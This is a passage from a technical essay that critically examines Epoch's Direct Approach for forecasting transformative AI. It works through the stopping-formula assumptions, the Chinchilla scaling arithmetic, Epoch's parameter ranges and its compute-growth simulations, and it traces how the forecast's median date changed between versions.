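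The Direct Approach also describes the same weakness with a second model, the attending fraction, in which a judge takes in only some fraction of the evidence but weighs that part correctly. For example, someone checking whether a computer made an image looks for malformed details and ignores the exact colour of every pixel, although a single pixel could in principle be strong evidence. A judge who attends to a tenth of the tokens shifts their belief, on average, by a tenth of the correct amount per token, just like a judge with a slowdown factor of 10. The Direct Approach treats the two models as interchangeable.

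Both judges shift by the same amount on average, but they behave very differently. A slow judge with a factor of 10 who reports odds of 9 to 1 has read enough text to justify odds of 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one. This judge is almost never wrong, and reads about 25% further than the formula gives because early stops at the wrong threshold are so rare. A judge who attends to a tenth of the tokens and reports 90% is right 90% of the time.

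This difference bears on an objection from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, in his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. He found the slowdown assumption irritating because people could notice that they update too slowly, estimate by how much, and correct for it. He is right about the slow judge. Somebody who says "90%" a hundred times and is never wrong will learn from feedback to stop earlier, and S should shrink towards 1 with practice. But a judge cannot correct for evidence they never noticed, so the objection has little force if S stands for inattention, which is the better reading.

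Sempere suspected that people also make errors of direction, taking evidence for a human as evidence for a model. These errors do more harm than slowness. Suppose a judge misreads the direction of a random 45% of tokens but otherwise weighs them correctly. The average shift is again a tenth of the ideal one (0.55 − 0.45), but the noise does not shrink. When each token carries little evidence, this judge reaches a threshold after about 2.4 divided by the gap tokens, not much later than the ideal judge, but is right only 55% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the judge would have to set thresholds ten times further out and read 100 times as much as the ideal judge.

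How much this matters depends on how the experimenter measures S. If they record only when people say they are 90% sure, careless judges will seem to need little text. If they instead measure how much text people need to be right 90% of the time, S will include the effect of their errors. Consistent errors are harder to account for, because a judge with a mistaken idea of how models write can grow more confident in the wrong answer the longer they read, and no value of S describes such a judge.

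### Tokens that depend on one another

The simple form of Wald's identity applies only when the steps are independent, but each word in a text depends on the words before it. For example, "Tupelo" is very unlikely in general but likely after "Elvis Presley was born in". The judge therefore has to compare the probability that a human would produce the whole text so far with the probability that the model would.

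Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by treating language as a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means that the statistics of the text do not change with position. Ergodic means that averages taken along one sufficiently long text settle at the averages for the whole language. Under these assumptions, the generalised Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem implies that a model's average penalty per token, along almost any long text, converges to its cross-entropy. The log-odds after k tokens of human text are therefore about k times the loss gap, as with independent tokens, so Barnett and Besiroglu reuse the stopping formula. They acknowledge that real language is neither stationary nor ergodic, because a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back.

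The theorem concerns very long texts, so it gives little support to a figure of seven tokens. But the stopping formula doesn't require most of the theorem. Given the text so far, the expected step on human text is the KL divergence between the human's and the model's probabilities for the next token. The actual step differs from this by an error that averages zero whatever came before. Sums of such errors are called martingales, and statisticians can analyze them without assuming independence. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025), a method for detecting machine-written text, relies on a central limit theorem for them. The formula does require the divergence per token to stay roughly the same from text to text and from page to page.

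A model's gap probably varies between documents, so the length the formula gives for the average gap can be far from what an ideal judge would need. If half of all documents were boilerplate, with a gap of 0.01, and the other half were original prose, with a gap of 0.49, the average gap would be 0.25, like Chinchilla's, and the formula would give seven tokens. An ideal judge would need 176 tokens for the boilerplate and fewer than four for the original prose, or about 90 on average.

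Sempere wondered whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries, the case that matters most for transformative AI, break the assumption. He also asked which texts language is supposed to be ergodic over, since no training set contains the papers of the future. Suppose that such papers make up 1% of a corpus and that a model's gap on them is 1 nat, four times the overall average. This gap would barely affect the overall loss, but a judge could recognise a paper written by the model from a quarter of the length that the formula gives. If the gap on new science also closes more slowly with compute than the gap on ordinary text, the error grows as models improve.

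A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* pointed out that events in the world come before the text that reports them, so a stationary model of text alone leaves out part of what determines the text. For example, a model could write a report of an experiment that nobody did, with no flaw that a reader could find. A judge who saw only the text would accept the report, but would reject it if they could visit the laboratory. The commenter thought the assumption that text can be modeled this way probably makes the forecast dates too early, which seems right.

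Sempere was warier of ergodicity than of the other simplifications, which he expected to introduce little error, though he said he had not thought much about ergodicity. He liked the approach overall and recommended publishing it. His ranking seems right, because an experiment on ordinary web text can correct a bad estimate of S but cannot measure a gap on discoveries that nobody has made.

### Human text and model text

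The derivation above assumed that the judge was reading human text, but k-performance is about reading the model's output. In that case the log-odds drift towards "model", and the average step over the tokens that the model writes is the sum of q × ln(q/p). This is the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p). Training loss measures the forward divergence, KL(p‖q), because training scores the model on human text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe the same mismatch in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*: cross-entropy training minimises the forward divergence, while people who rate a model's output measure something closer to the reverse. Barnett and Besiroglu give a stopping formula for each direction, but the scaling law supplies only the forward divergence, and they use it for both.

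If the model's probabilities are close to the human ones, the substitution is harmless. In the earlier "yes" or "no" example, where the model gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of even odds, the forward divergence was 0.223 nats. The reverse is 0.193 nats, which is close enough for a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the forward and reverse divergences are 0.00503 and 0.00501 nats.

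The forward and reverse divergences can differ greatly when one source sometimes writes what the other almost never does. Suppose that a model matches human writing perfectly except that, 1% of the time, it writes a word that a human would put there with a probability of only one in a hundred million. The forward divergence is only 0.010, because human text almost never contains these words, so the only penalty is for the 1% of probability that the model took from other words. The reverse divergence is 0.128, nearly 13 times as large, because each such word is strong evidence that the model wrote the text.

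Training pushes models towards this kind of fault. The loss is very large when a model gives almost no probability to a word that then occurs, but it rises only slightly when the model spreads a little probability over words that never occur. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, pointed out that minimising the forward divergence therefore tends to produce models that cover everything in the data but sometimes generate samples that are very unlikely under the true distribution. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes language models as spreading probability in this way at every word.

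This is also Sempere's objection about rare telltale signs. A model's output may be mostly indistinguishable from a human's but occasionally contain something obvious, like a malformed hand in a picture or an unnatural move in chess. One such token takes the judge from uncertainty to near-certainty, far past the 90% threshold, which breaks the formula's assumption that the judge's confidence rises gradually to the threshold and stops there.

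In the example above, each normal word shifts the ideal judge towards "human" by only 0.010, while a single flaw is enough for it to decide that the model wrote the text. If 219 words pass without a flaw, the judge reaches 90% confidence that the text is human, which happens with 11% of the model's texts. On average the judge stops after 89 words. The formula gives 175 with the forward divergence and 14 with the reverse. The forward divergence, which looks like the wrong one to use, therefore overestimates the average by a factor of two, while the seemingly correct reverse divergence underestimates it by a factor of more than six because of the overshoot.

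For an ideal judge, a factor of two would be a minor error here, and Sempere was right not to worry much about it. The slowdown factor, S, makes the error larger. With S = 10, the formula predicts that a human judge needs 1,750 words, but people are good at noticing obvious flaws, and someone who ignored everything else would still meet the first one after 100 words on average. S therefore varies between models, from small when faults are rare and obvious to large when they are frequent and faint, so a value measured on one model can't be applied to another.

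Developers can remove some of the obvious faults in a model's text by excluding the least likely words during generation, the "truncation sampling" in the 2022 paper's title. The output is then harder to detect than the training loss suggests. But the truncated model gives zero probability to some words that humans do use, so its forward divergence is infinite, and the loss on the scaling curve no longer describes the system that produces the text.

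During training a model continues human text, but when it generates text it continues its own, so mistakes might compound. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the quality of generated sequences can degrade with length when no model of the chosen type fits the data exactly. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, trace this degradation to how the distance between sequences is measured. When they use the KL divergence of the whole sequence, the ratio of the error to the best achievable error does not grow with length. This favours the Direct Approach, which adds up the gap token by token.

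There is a way to get a guarantee from the forward divergence alone. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider a test that sees a human-written opening and the next k tokens, which come from either the human or the model. They define its advantage as the difference between how often it flags the model's continuation and how often it flags the human's. Written in terms of the loss gap, their bound is

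advantage ≤ √(k × loss gap / 2)

for every possible test. It requires neither ergodicity nor an assumption about where the judge stops, and it covers rare flaws and compounding mistakes. It is also much stricter. To keep the advantage below 10 percentage points, so that a judge who guesses is right at most 55% of the time, k can be no more than 0.02 divided by the gap. At a gap of 0.001 that is 20 tokens, where the stopping formula gives 1,758.

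The bound applies to ideal judges, and human judges are weaker, so a forecaster has some reason to accept the longer figure. But a forecaster who insists on the guarantee for a text of the same length would need a gap 88 times smaller, which takes more than 12 orders of magnitude more compute on the published Chinchilla curve.

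## How much training compute does the threshold imply?

Once a forecaster has chosen a length of text and a slowdown factor, the stopping formula gives the loss gap that a model must reach. The compute needed to reach that gap depends on how the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens, as the comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla showed. The Direct Approach assumes the division that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

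### The smallest gap for a given budget

By the 6ND rule, a budget of C FLOP fixes the product of parameters and tokens, N × D, at C/6. A developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The size term, A/N^α, then falls by α percent of its value, and the data term, B/D^β, rises by β percent of its value. At the best division the two changes cancel out:

α × size term = β × data term

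With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the size term should make up 45% of the gap and the data term 55%. Solving for N and D gives the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α + β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α + β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

Here αA is 138.2 and βB is 115.0, so G is 1.2016^(1/0.62), or 1.34. The exponents on C/6 are about 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same values. Barnett and Besiroglu print G without its exponent, which would make it 1.20. This error raises the gap by less than 0.1%, because the loss is nearly flat around the best division of compute between parameters and tokens.

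Putting N and D back into the Chinchilla law makes both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows. Their coefficients are A × G^(−α) = 367.5 and B × G^β = 446.2, which gives

smallest loss gap = 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154)

The exponent is αβ/(α + β), or 0.1535 before rounding.

Chinchilla, which was trained with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, provides a check. For that budget, the formula gives a gap of 0.240 nats, from a model with 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. The real Chinchilla had about twice the parameters and half the tokens, which raises the calculated gap by only 0.007 nats, to 0.247. Hoffmann and colleagues had used several methods to estimate the best size for this budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and chose the upper end.

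### A worked example

With a slowdown factor of 53, Chinchilla's k-performance rises from 7 tokens to about 380, or a few paragraphs. This example assumes transformative AI requires a k-performance of 21,000 tokens with the same judge. The slowdown factor and the 21,000-token requirement both come from the middle of Epoch's ranges. The calculation has four steps.

1. The loss gap must be 53 × 1.758 / 21,000 = 0.0044 nats, about a fifty-sixth of Chinchilla's.
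2. Dividing 814 by this gap gives about 183,000.
3. Undoing the exponent means raising 183,000 to the power 1/0.1535, or 6.51. The logarithm of 183,000 to base 10 is 5.263, and 5.263 × 6.51 is about 34.3, so C/6 is about 1.9 × 10^34.
4. Multiplying by 6 gives a compute requirement of 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP.

This requirement is about 200 billion times Chinchilla's compute. For a single typical scientific paper of 5,600 tokens, the gap can be as large as 0.0166 nats, and the requirement falls to 2.1 × 10^31 FLOP. Shortening the text by a factor of less than four therefore cuts the required compute by a factor of more than 5,000.

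The required gap is inversely proportional to the length of text, so the compute grows as the length to the power 6.51. Ten times the text requires about 10^6.5, or three million, times the compute. The relationship between compute and k-performance is a straight line only on a graph with logarithmic axes, where its slope is 0.154. Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear, as does *Now this is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' explanation of the method for other forecasters. A reader who took "linear" literally would expect ten times the text to require ten times the compute.

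Multiplying the slowdown factor S by some amount lowers the compute requirement as much as multiplying k by the same amount raises it, because the formula depends only on the ratio of k to S. A judge who is ten times slower lowers the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The better people are at spotting machine-written text, therefore, the later the forecast date for transformative AI.

The example also implies a very strange model, since the best division of 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP is about 4 × 10^15 parameters and 4.7 × 10^18 tokens, more than three million times as much text as Chinchilla had. Hoffmann and colleagues' main estimate was that a model of one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, which they already considered far more than developers were using. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* worried that additional text with little connection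 to science could keep lowering the overall loss without improving scientific ability. This worry looks serious, because if the world had 120 million papers of 5,600 tokens each, they would total about 7 × 10^11 tokens, one part in seven million of what the example needs. The requirement is therefore best read as effective compute, assuming developers will find some substitute for the missing text.

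### Epoch's ranges

Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff to estimate k and S, then averaged the estimates using the arithmetic or geometric mean, depending on which seemed more suitable. They then described each quantity with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the quantity's logarithm) rather than a single value.

Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k-performance in the interactive version of the model. It gives a median of 53.1 for the slowdown factor, with a 15% chance of a value below 9.84 and a 15% chance of one above 290. It calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognise model text.

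The staff anchored k to the length of a scientific paper, because Epoch considered the automation of science a strong candidate for a transformative task. It took the length from Fire and Guestrin's 2019 analysis of 120 million papers, which found an average of 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, that makes 5,600 tokens. (Epoch writes "0.75 tokens/word", but only the inverse gives its answer.)

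The middle of the range is nearly four times this length, which makes sense because a judge can still tell that a model wrote a text as long as the model's k-performance. A judge who attends to one token in 53 and weighs it correctly would identify the source of a complete paper about 69% of the time if the model's k-performance were 21,000, compared with 83% if it were 5,600.

A commenter on Barnett's post doubted that the length of the finished paper was the right length to use, because the equations that describe reality tend to be short, but a person has to keep many things in mind to find them. Under the Direct Approach, a forecaster who thought the reasoning behind a paper took ten times as much text as the paper itself would have to add 6.5 orders of magnitude to the training compute estimate.

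The following table keeps the slowdown factor at 53 and varies the length.

| Required k-performance (tokens) | What it represents | Loss gap (nats) | Compute requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | What 10^25 FLOP would already achieve | 0.155 | 10^25 |
| 2,000 | Lower end of Epoch's 80% range | 0.047 | 2.5 × 10^28 |
| 5,600 | One typical paper | 0.017 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| 21,000 | Middle of Epoch's range | 0.0044 | 1.1 × 10^35 |
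| 222,000 | Upper end of Epoch's 80% range | 0.00042 | 5.3 × 10^41 |

Varying the slowdown factor while keeping the length at 21,000 tokens changes the compute estimate almost as much. A factor of 290 gives about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and a factor of 9.84 gives about 7 × 10^39.

If k and S vary independently and the constants of the Chinchilla law stay at their published values, the middle 80% of the resulting distribution runs from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP, a span of 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20, so their method is not much of an improvement on this measure.

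They argued that experiments could narrow their range by several orders of magnitude, but could not do the same for brain-based estimates. To measure the slowdown factor, they proposed revealing a text to volunteers one word at a time, and paying them both for deciding quickly and for being right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. For k, they suggested calculating how much compute the method implies for human-level play at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing this with the compute actually needed. Even if the first experiment fixed the slowdown factor exactly, the 80% range would still cover about 13 orders of magnitude, because more than half of the variance comes from k.

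No outside group has provided forecasts to check the staff poll against either. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about some of the model's other inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that the tournament collected no forecasts for the parameters that determine the compute requirement.

Epoch's interactive model also varies the constants of the Chinchilla law, and here the method is questionable. It gives A and B standard deviations of 25 and the exponents α and β standard deviations of 0.05, with no mention of any correlation between them. But the constants of a fitted curve are not free to move separately, because the curve has to keep passing through the data. If both exponents rise by 0.05 and A and B stay put, Chinchilla's calculated gap drops from 0.25 to 0.06 nats. If both fall by 0.05,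 it rises to 0.95. Neither curve describes the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, yet the requirement in the worked example moves to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP in the first case and 6 × 10^41 in the second. Some of the width of Epoch's distribution therefore comes from curves that the evidence had already ruled out. Epoch also lists A as 306 where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. This looks like a typing error, and would only cut the requirement by about half. (The corrected constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* change it by more.)

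### Updating on the absence of transformative AI

With the law's constants fixed, about 7% of this distribution lies below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote. A reader of Barnett's post noticed that the first version of the full model gave a probability of about 12% that transformative AI already existed, more than the 11% it gave to the next four years. Barnett replied that he had estimated each parameter from first principles, without checking whether the result put transformative AI in the past, and didn't think 12% was that bad for such a model. He hadn't corrected it yet because he didn't know the best way to do so.

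Cotra dealt with the same problem by cutting off part of her distribution and rescaling the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu rejected this because the probability would jump from zero to a substantial value at 10^25 FLOP. Seeing that 10^25 FLOP produces nothing close to transformative AI should also make us more doubtful that 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough.

They chose a Poisson process instead, a standard model of events that happen at random at some average rate. In their version, transformative AI arrives at a rate that rises with the size of the largest training run:

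arrivals expected per year = (C/C₀)^0.3

C₀ is the amount of training compute at which one arrival of transformative AI is expected per year. Its starting distribution is the distribution of compute requirements. Epoch then entered a simplified history of 8 years at 10^17 FLOP, 2 years at 10^23 and 1 year at 10^25, all without transformative AI. In a Poisson process, the probability of no arrivals is e raised to the power of minus the expected number of arrivals.

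For C₀ = 10^25, the three periods contribute 0.03, 0.50 and 1 expected arrivals, for a total of 1.53. The probability of seeing none is e^(−1.53), or 22%, so this value of C₀ keeps 22% of its original weight. A value of 10^23 keeps only 0.2%, 10^28 keeps 82%, and 10^35 keeps nearly all. Epoch then rescales the weights, calculates the probability that transformative AI would arrive within a year at each level of compute, and uses that as the new distribution. The update removes most of the probability below 10^25 FLOP without a sharp cutoff, and moves the median by at most about one order of magnitude.

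The exponent of 0.3 determines how much the failures count against larger requirements as well as how smooth the update is, though Epoch says it affects only the smoothness. A C₀ of 10^28 would keep nearly all of its weight with an exponent of 1, but only 17% with an exponent of 0.1. Barnett and Besiroglu said they had no principled method for the update, and this one is a reasonable compromise. But it fits poorly with the rest of the Direct Approach, which treats the requirement as a threshold that a model either reaches or doesn't, while the update treats it as something that affects the odds each year.

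### Shrinking an upper bound

The second, larger adjustment accounts for the compute requirement being an upper bound, as in the chess example. AI could become transformative without passing for a human scientist, and Convergence Analysis points out that it might also do so by some route other than science. The first interactive model treated the upper bound as the actual requirement, so its dates were later than its own assumptions implied.

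In July 2023, Epoch changed this by shrinking the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP. It takes the number of orders of magnitude between a requirement and 10^25, and multiplies that number by 5/7:

new exponent = 25 + (5/7) × (old exponent − 25)

A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 10 orders of magnitude above 10^25. Five sevenths of 10 is 7.1, so the new requirement is 7.1 orders of magnitude above 10^25, or about 10^32 FLOP. The same calculation reduces 10^30 to about 4 × 10^28 and 10^40 to about 5 × 10^35.

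Epoch justified the reduction by arguing that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement, as long as current types of model remain dominant. This supports a reduction about as large as the one Epoch made in the middle of the distribution, but not the fraction 5/7, which Epoch does not derive. It is also unclear why the reduction should be less than one and a half orders of magnitude for a requirement of 10^30 but more than four for a requirement of 10^40.

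Shrinking narrows the distribution as well as lowering it, so a range of 18 orders of magnitude becomes one of about 13. The narrowing is harder to defend, because nobody knows how far the bound lies above the true requirement, and that uncertainty should widen the distribution. Subtracting an uncertain number of orders of magnitude, say between zero and six, would have lowered the median by the same amount without making the forecast look more precise.

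### Barnett's own estimates

Barnett never presented the model's output as his own opinion. In his 2023 post, he put his central estimate at 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms, and considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper limit. He based the estimate on how long a text Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently. Someone who thinks it could do this for a tweet but not a short blog post would conclude that the slowdown factor is at least 10 but less than 50. For a typical paper, a factor of 10 implies about 10^36 FLOP and a factor of 50 about 3 × 10^31, close to Barnett's range. One reader did the same exercise with ChatGPT and chose a factor of 25 to 75, a range that includes the staff's median.

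This shortcut changes what the slowdown factor means, because it now comes from an impression of how long a model stays coherent. A judge might recognise a model by its style long before it contradicts itself, in which case the true slowdown factor would be smaller and the compute requirement larger. But coherence is closer to what a forecaster cares about, and the shortcut needs only the ratio of the transformative text's length to the length a known model can already handle. Compute must grow by a factor of that ratio raised to the power 6.51.

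Later in 2023, Barnett centred his estimate on about 10^32 FLOP with that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He had lowered the model's figure by a few orders of magnitude because it was an upper bound, much as Epoch did with its 5/7. A critic still found the model's requirement too high. He thought training a system to imitate people was a very inefficient way to make it capable, and he expected developers to switch to something better. He found roughly 10^29 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, more plausible. Barnett answered that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about three orders of magnitude, counting better algorithms, so his 10^32 was only 2.3 such steps away.

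## How does a compute requirement become a year?

A requirement such as Barnett's 10^32 FLOP becomes a date once a forecaster decides how fast the compute behind the largest training run will grow. In May 2023, Epoch released an interactive model that calculates, for each year of the century,

effective compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI simulates the century many times. Each simulation draws a compute requirement, growth rates and ceilings at random from their distributions and keeps them for the rest of the century. Transformative AI arrives in the simulation in the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which it has arrived by then.

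The result is the year in which somebody could afford the training run. The model includes no time for building the data centre or putting the finished system to use, which biases its dates early.

### Starting values, growth rates and ceilings

Epoch estimates that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, based on a tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4. It assumes that spending then grows by 146% to 246% a year (80% interval), or roughly threefold. At that rate, a single run would cost more than gross world product by about 2037, so Epoch caps spending at a share of gross world product, between 0.0137% and 1.46% (80% interval). The median cap of 0.14% was worth about $165 billion in 2023.

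A dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. Epoch gets this figure by assuming that a top chip costs $5,000, a price it chose so that the total would match what developers were actually getting for their money. (By a later estimate from Epoch AI, the H100, the chip on which buyers spent most that year, cost about $30,000.)

Chips improve in two ways in the model. Their general speed follows a curve from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which related the performance of 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 to the size of their transistors and the number of their cores. Transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of an atom, and each core needs some minimum number of transistors, so the curve flattens between 2027 and 2035, with a median of 2033. Chips should then manage 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second. At $5,000 a chip and three years of use, that is about 5 to 50 times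 as much compute per dollar as in 2023. (Epoch's own figure of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar appears to be the lifetime output of a whole chip.)

Chips also become better suited to AI work, for example by using less precise numbers. Epoch's staff expected this specialisation to add about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. The model caps the total gain at 250-fold, because Google's first specialised AI chip was 15 to 30 times faster than the graphics chips of its day and later ones added another factor of ten.

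To estimate algorithmic progress, Epoch started from a computer vision study that found efficiency had improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It multiplied this rate by a factor for how much faster or slower progress would be in potentially transformative models. Epoch's staff expected slower progress, with a median factor of 0.66, so the central rate is 0.27 orders of magnitude, or 1.8-fold, a year. They also guessed at a limit on total future gains.

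| Input | Value in 2023 | Growth per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $61 million | 146–246% | 0.0137–1.46% of world product |
| World product | $117 trillion | 0.4–4.75% | None |
| FLOP per dollar, general chip speed | 4 × 10^17 | About 0.12 orders of magnitude at first | Flat from 2027–2035 |
| FLOP per dollar, specialisation | Included above | 0.04–0.25 orders of magnitude | 250-fold |
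| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 0.244–0.775 orders of magnitude, times 0.36–1.24 | 2.2–12 orders of magnitude |

Spending and algorithmic efficiency slow down gradually as they approach their ceilings. If v is the value on the extrapolated trend and l is the ceiling, the model uses

actual value = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

When the trend is at a tenth of the ceiling, the actual value is 5% below the trend. The actual value is 63% of the ceiling when the trend reaches the ceiling, and 95% of the ceiling when the trend is at three times the ceiling. If spending on the trend grows threefold a year, nearly all of the slowdown happens within about three years.

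Two formulas in Epoch's appendix contradict its text. One takes the larger of the specialisation gain and 250, but capping the gain at 250 requires taking the smaller. The other, for how long a chip stays in use, uses the ratio of this year's chip speed to last year's instead of the growth rate. The calculations below follow the text.

### A central case by hand

In 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar bought 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP (10^25.4). Suppose the requirement is 10^32 FLOP. This is Barnett's later central estimate, and also roughly what remains of the 10^35 FLOP in the earlier worked example after Epoch's reduction for the upper bound. Effective compute then has to grow by 6.6 orders of magnitude from its 2023 level.

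Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates in orders of magnitude add. The next table shows the sum, without applying the ceilings, for the spending growth rate that Epoch used until October 2023 (34% to 91% a year) and for the one it has used since.

| Orders of magnitude per year | Earlier spending rate | Current spending rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| General chip speed | 0.12 | 0.12 |
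| Specialisation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Algorithms | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Years to gain 6.6 orders of magnitude | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| Year in which 10^32 is reached | 2032 | 2030 |

Raising the compute requirement tenfold delays the date by only 1.4 years at the earlier growth rate and about one year at the current rate, as long as compute growth doesn't hit a ceiling.

### After the ceilings

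At current rates, spending is the first factor to reach its ceiling. The central trend reaches the ceiling of 0.14% of world product in 2030. It would reach the lowest ceiling in Epoch's range in 2028 and the highest in late 2032, so a hundredfold difference in how much the world is willing to spend changes the date by less than five years. At the earlier, slower rate, the central trend would not have reached the 0.14% ceiling until about 2040.

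With every input at its central value, growth slows in stages:

| Period | What is still growing quickly | Orders of magnitude per year | Years per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | Spending, chips, specialisation, algorithms | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2030–2033 | Chips, specialisation, algorithms | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2033–2042 | Specialisation, algorithms | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| 2042–2046 | Specialisation | 0.11 | 9 |
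| After 2046 | Nothing (spending follows world product) | 0.01 | 90 |

By 2046, effective compute in this case is a little under 10^38 FLOP, and it grows by only about half an order of magnitude over the rest of the century. A simulation with a requirement of 10^36 FLOP reaches transformative AI around 2040, but one with a requirement of 10^40 never does. Epoch's forecast currently gives an 85% chance of transformative AI by 2050 but only 91% by 2100, because effective compute has stopped growing in most of the simulations that have not reached it by mid-century.

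The table leaves out one effect that works the other way. In the model, developers keep chips longer when new ones improve slowly, replacing them after 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the annual growth in chip speed. At the central rates, chips last 1.6 years at first, 3.3 years once general speed has levelled off, and 12 years once gains from specialisation end too. Each dollar buys more compute when a chip lasts longer, so the two slowdowns together bring a one-off seven- to eightfold gain in compute per dollar.

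None of the growth rates accounts for the effects of AI itself. In Tom Davidson's more elaborate model, AI that can do part of the research speeds up the growth of its own inputs. Epoch warned that a purely extrapolative model like its own can overstate the chance of very late dates. A commenter on Barnett's post put his range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP into Davidson's model and got dates from 2029 to 2044. When the commenter also doubled the returns to software research, which he thought fitted the data better, the range narrowed to 2027 to 2033. *Takeoff speeds update* later ran the same model with newer Epoch figures, in which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, and with an estimate of how much research AI could already automate. It projected full automation of the economy around 2030.

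### How the median changed between versions

The method's headline result has moved by more than a decade since it first appeared. The reader of Barnett's post who chose his own slowdown factor after using ChatGPT reported a median of about 2041 from the original notebook. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* and Convergence Analysis later recorded the interactive model's output.

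| Version | Median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook, early 2023 | About 2041 | – | – | – |
| Interactive model, 2023 | 2036 | – | 70% | 80% |
| Interactive model, May 2024 | 2033 | 42% | 71% | 79% |
| Notebook, May 2024 | 2054 | 10% | 43% | 83% |
| Epoch's web page now | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

The notebook and the interactive model are different forecasts, although people sometimes quote them as one. Convergence Analysis suspected that they use different values for k-performance and the slowdown factor, and that they generate the distribution of requirements differently. It considered the interactive model more faithful to the Direct Approach. Barnett described the notebook as frequently updated, but there is no public account of how its median went from 2041 to 2054.

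Epoch kept a change log for the interactive model. On 31 July 2023 it started shrinking the compute requirements, which made the dates earlier, and replaced a staff poll on the speed of algorithmic progress (0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year) with a range from computer vision (0.21 to 0.65), which made the dates later. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations.

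The largest change to the growth rates came on 20 October 2023, when Epoch raised its range for annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246% and its range for algorithmic progress to the present 0.244–0.775. In January 2024 it also changed how it displayed the results. The figures had shown the probability of each arrival year on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. If a fifth of the simulations did not reach transformative AI by then, a real probability of 40% would have appeared as 50%.

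The log's last entry is from March 2024, when Epoch switched off the interactive controls, which no longer worked with its redesigned website, and published the code instead. The log contains no explanation of why Convergence Analysis found a median of 2033 in May 2024 when the page now gives 2029, or why the probability by 2050 rose from 71% to 85%.

The appendix still uses the first version's ranges, with spending growing by 34% to 91% a year and algorithms improving by 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, before the discount for moving from vision to other models. Rebuilding the central case from the appendix gives effective compute growth of 0.80 orders of magnitude a year, which reaches 10^32 in 2031 instead of 2030.

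The current forecast also includes a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2025. Dropping the simulations in which it did leaves a 52% chance by 2030 and makes the median about a year later.

### Spending and hardware since 2023

The October revision depended on which past training runs Epoch AI extrapolated from. Its *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) had estimated the cost of 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 by dividing the compute each used by the compute a dollar bought at the time. Costs grew threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) across all the systems, but only 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) among 25 especially large systems since late 2015. Epoch first used the trend for large systems, which seems the natural choice for forecasting the largest run, and then switched to the trend for all systems.

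The 2023 report had leaned towards the slower trend. Its best guess was that a run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP, in 2040, whereas extending the faster trend gave 2032. But it also noted that two of the earliest large systems behind the slower trend, versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, had used an exceptional amount of compute, which made later growth look small. The slower trend also could not last, because ordinary systems would soon have overtaken the large ones.

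Later data favour the switch. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training large models was growing 2.4-fold a year. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. The model's revised range is 2.5- to 3.5-fold.

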